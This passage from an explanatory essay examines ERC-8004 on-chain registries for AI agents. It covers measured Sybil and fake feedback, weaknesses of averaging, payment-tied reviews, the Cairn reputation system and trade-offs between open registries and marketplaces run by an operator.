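ERC-8004 leaves this choice to its readers. The standard defines three public agent registries on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the first draft in August 2025.

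| Registry | What it stores | Who may write |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, with a link to a file describing its services | Anyone can register an agent; its owner and the operators they appoint can then update it |
| Reputation | For each piece of feedback, a number, optional tags and an optional link to a file | Any account except the agent's owner and appointed operators |
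| Validation | A request to check an agent's work, and the checker's answer from 0 to 100 | The owner or operator makes the request, and the chosen checker answers |

The identity token has the same format as digital collectibles. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, its owner can transfer it and the feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so an owner can sell a good reputation. The prospect of a sale gives the seller a reason to behave well until then, but the record doesn't show how the buyer will behave. The blockchain records the date of the transfer, so a careful partner can discount earlier feedback.

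*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, uses a token that its owner cannot transfer. The owner could still give someone else the private key that controls the account, and the ledger would not record the handover.

The later draft of the standard allowed feedback only from clients with the agent's signed permission, and required scores to be between 0 and 100. According to the draft, permission would only partly prevent spam, since an owner could give permission to fake clients. The version in use has neither rule. Quicknode (2026), a company that runs an explorer for the registries, explains that anyone with an Ethereum wallet can submit feedback unless they own or operate the agent.

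Reviewers also don't have to describe any dealing with the agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an early entry that gives an agent 80 points. In the comment, the reviewer praises the standardisation of agent interactions and predicts that it will change the industry, but mentions no task or payment. The ledger preserves such an entry as written, but a blockchain cannot determine by itself whether information is true, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*.

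The Validation Registry is meant to provide independent checks. A checker might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that the agent ran a particular program. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed this registry only on test networks.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all identity and reputation entries up to 13 May 2026 from Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback.

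| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
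| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. More than half of the agents on Ethereum and over a third on Base had no link to a file. On BSC, most agents had a valid file, but few of those files declared a service, and a single template describing a trading agent accounted for about 49,000 registrations. Xiong and colleagues call the declared services live, but they base this on what the file declares, so the share of agents that would answer a request may be even lower.

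Mass registration is not always deceptive, since some platforms register agents in bulk and then hand them out. One account on Base received 6,975 tokens and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

Reviewers used the same numeric field in the Reputation Registry for ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. Even under the tag "review", some reviewers on Ethereum apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. For 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, the average scores on the two blockchains were unrelated. On Base, about 41% of the rated agents had no link to a registration file at the end of the period, so it is unclear what their reviewers were rating.

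The registry's own summary function returns a plain average, and a single entry can hold a value as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. To move the average of n entries from m to a target τ, an attacker needs one entry with the value

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9. One entry of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

Limiting each entry to a value between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but not the invented buyers in the earlier example. Most agents have so few reviews that one more perfect score, which costs cents or less, raises the median agent's score to 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, need five or fewer perfect scores to reach 90.

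Xiong and colleagues compare the median cost of a false review on Base with the payments agents had received. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median amount received was $0.70, or 259 times that cost. Past payments are only a rough measure of what an attacker could gain, but the small sums suggest that few owners have had much to gain from a false reputation so far.

### How reliable the Sybil flags are

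Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing where their money came from. A new account needs a small sum to pay for its first transaction. The researchers identified the account that first sent each reviewer money, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose money led back to the same source. They excluded smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, as funding sources.

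This test can flag honest reviewers. If two strangers buy their first coins from the same exchange, the exchange's account may be the first funder of both. A platform that gives new users a little money would create the same problem. Xiong and colleagues do not describe removing exchanges from the data.

The test can also miss Sybil identities if their owner funds each one from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of these accounts then stopped making transactions. The funding test alone would not connect them, and the researchers found the group by tracing who had operated the contract.

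The flagged reviewers' behaviour suggests that many of them are coordinated. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback, about three quarters of the blockchain's total, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. But coordinated feedback may not be self-promotion. Among agents that also had other feedback, flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9 on BSC and hardly changed it on Base. Some flagged accounts might belong to automated rating services that use several wallets. Their scores could then be sincere, but counting each account as a separate reviewer would still overstate the number of independent opinions.

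The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the case against the registry does not depend on them. At least 98.7% of feedback on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the type of payment used by x402, a payment protocol for agents. Some of them may have used a free service or paid in another way, but a reader cannot tell them apart from reviewers who never used the agent.

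### Whether agents rate one another

Even honest ratings support indirect reciprocity only if the agents that give help also need it from others. That isn't the case in a registry where people rate software services.

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined ERC-8004 feedback on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had received no client feedback. Most of the feedback came from ordinary wallets, and agents rarely rated other agents, although the study gives no figure for these ratings.

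An agent can also use an ordinary wallet, so the study probably misses some of these ratings. Agents may also deal with each other without recording anything on a blockchain, particularly on Ethereum, where each entry costs more. OB-David acknowledges that Ethereum may not be the best place to look. Still, the public data so far contain no clear case of agents earning help by helping others.

### Tying feedback to payment

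Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard. Registries should hide agents that have no working file, and each tag should have a fixed unit and range. Summaries should use a median or a trimmed average and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

They also want every piece of feedback to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Reviewers can already attach proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, the funding test flagged 92.6% of the 770 pieces of feedback that came with such proof, the same share as for feedback without evidence.

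Of the 770 proofs, 669 cited a payment that the researchers could locate on the blockchain, and by subtraction, the funding test must have flagged at least about 610 of those. The data do not show whether the flagged reviewers paid agents they controlled, cited someone else's payments, or were genuine customers whose money came from a common source.

Even if each review requires a verified payment, an owner can post false reviews by buying from its own agent. Suppose a marketplace keeps 10% of each payment. An owner who pays its own agent $1 gets 90 cents back, so each false review costs about 10 cents. The 28 reviews that lift the unreliable supplier to 90 points then cost $2.80, compared with about 8 cents on Base today. If the registry also weights reviews by the amount paid, a false record of $1,000 in sales costs $100. Without a fee, the owner recovers everything except the transaction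 costs, so requiring payment deters false reviews only to the extent that some of the money goes to someone else.

Two further recommendations are meant to make influence harder to gain. Reviewers could put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their review, though somebody would have to judge the dispute. Registries could also limit each principal's influence by grouping reviewers who share a funder or a certified identity. The funding test would probably work less well as a rule than it did in the study, since owners who know about it can fund their accounts separately.

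### Reputation as community memory

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, treat shared records as a form of memory. Agents now store what they learn about unreliable tools and data sources, but they usually don't share it. Their system, Cairn, lets an agent look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and rate it afterwards. Ratings range from 0 to 1 and can include a written reason. With an extension for the coding tool Claude Code, a small language model can write the ratings automatically.

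Cairn starts with α = β = 1 for each rated item. A rating s adds s to α and 1 − s to β, and the average rating is α/(α + β). The system then pulls this average towards 0.5 by giving it a weight of n/(n + 3), where n is the number of recent ratings, so the pull weakens as n grows. A single rating of 0 therefore lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.46.

This caution limits the effect of one false report but not of many. In the example of the unreliable supplier, the four real ratings of 0.2 give a score of 0.39, and adding ten invented ratings of 1 raises it to 0.70.

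In simulations, Chard and colleagues found that the score closely tracked how often an agent succeeded. The system also tolerated agents that rated every other agent 0, as long as honest raters were in the majority. Once these dishonest agents approached half of the population, nearly all honest agents had poor scores. Colluding groups that praised each other became hard to detect at about the same point. The simulations fixed the number of dishonest raters in advance and did not let an attacker create more, so they show what share of the population Sybil identities would need to reach, but not how to prevent an attacker from reaching it.

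In another simulation, using reputations to choose partners made it harder to keep those reputations up to date. The system identified almost all liars when agents chose partners at random, but hardly any when agents dealt only with well-rated partners, because nobody collected new evidence about the others.

Cairn makes this worse by discounting old ratings quickly. It halves a rating's weight every three days, which suits a web service that may break or recover overnight but only weakly deters cheating. After 15 days, only about 3% of a bad rating's weight remains, so an agent that cheats can wait two weeks instead of buying a new name.

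Chard and colleagues also tested whether agents could find a suitable tool by describing a task. Cairn held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. In 65% of searches, the tool the agent had used was among the first five results. For tools with mostly negative ratings, the figure was only 34%, so an agent may not see a warning when it needs one.

In the largest test, a language model rated about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent's average rating was unrelated to its popularity on the site. A second model's ratings of some of the comments correlated closely with the first's (0.85). Popularity was therefore a poor substitute for judged quality, but the test didn't measure whether agents keep promises, and two language models can share the same errors. Anyone can read Cairn's records, but writing them requires a key from the service that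 hosts it. Its resistance to Sybil identities therefore depends largely on how carefully that service issues keys.

### Marketplaces with an operator

A marketplace operator can be the authority that Douceur thought a network needs. It can check who opens an account, see whether a sale took place, and allow only one review per sale. The Agent Commerce Protocol on Base does part of this. A client pays into a shared account, the agent does the work, and an evaluator may check the result. The money then goes to the agent, minus fees, or back to the client. Nearly all the payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace from feedback on Base had gone through this protocol. An operator with such records can reject a review from someone who never bought anything, but an owner who buys from its own agent would still pass this check.

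Users also have to trust the marketplace operator. An operator that earns a fee on every sale has a reason to keep busy sellers with poor records. It could also delete reviews, rank its own agents first or expel a competitor. Even when sales are verified, reviews may not be informative, as eBay's tiny share of negative reviews shows. An agent usually can't take its record to another marketplace, so an operator can treat established agents badly before leaving becomes worthwhile for them.

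Outsiders can also check an open registry. Xiong and colleagues could measure false and meaningless feedback because every entry was public. If a marketplace keeps its sales and accounts confidential, nobody outside the company can repeat that analysis, so a lower rate of visible fraud there may reflect better controls or less disclosure.

The two designs can be combined. Several marketplaces could sign receipts for completed sales, and reviewers could attach these receipts to entries in an open registry. Readers would decide which marketplaces' receipts to accept, much as EigenTrust relies on a few agents chosen in advance. A dishonest marketplace could still sign false receipts, but readers could then reject its receipts without discarding the rest of the record. But if readers accept receipts from different marketplaces, they will again disagree about who is in good standing.
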